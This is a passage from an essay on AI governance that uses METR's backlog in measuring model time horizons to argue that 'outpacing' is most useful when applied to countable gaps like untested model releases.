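This is one reason to keep the broader claim, which also covers dangers nobody has thought of. Anyone who accepts that claim will want reserves of staff, time and legal power that do not depend on a particular scenario.

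The phrase also draws attention to resources that all the safeguards share. A regulator with enough experts to examine any one model may not have enough to examine six in the same month. METR already has this problem. It needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and in the summer of 2026 its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no figure. Each missing figure may have a good explanation, but together they suggest developers are releasing models faster than METR can test them.

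"Outpacing" is a useful word for a backlog in model testing, because people can count the models released and the models tested. The remedy is also fairly clear, since a government could pay for more testers or make developers wait their turn. The broader claim that AI is outpacing understanding and governance can lead someone to look for such a backlog, but they can't use it to decide how many testers to hire or which models should wait.
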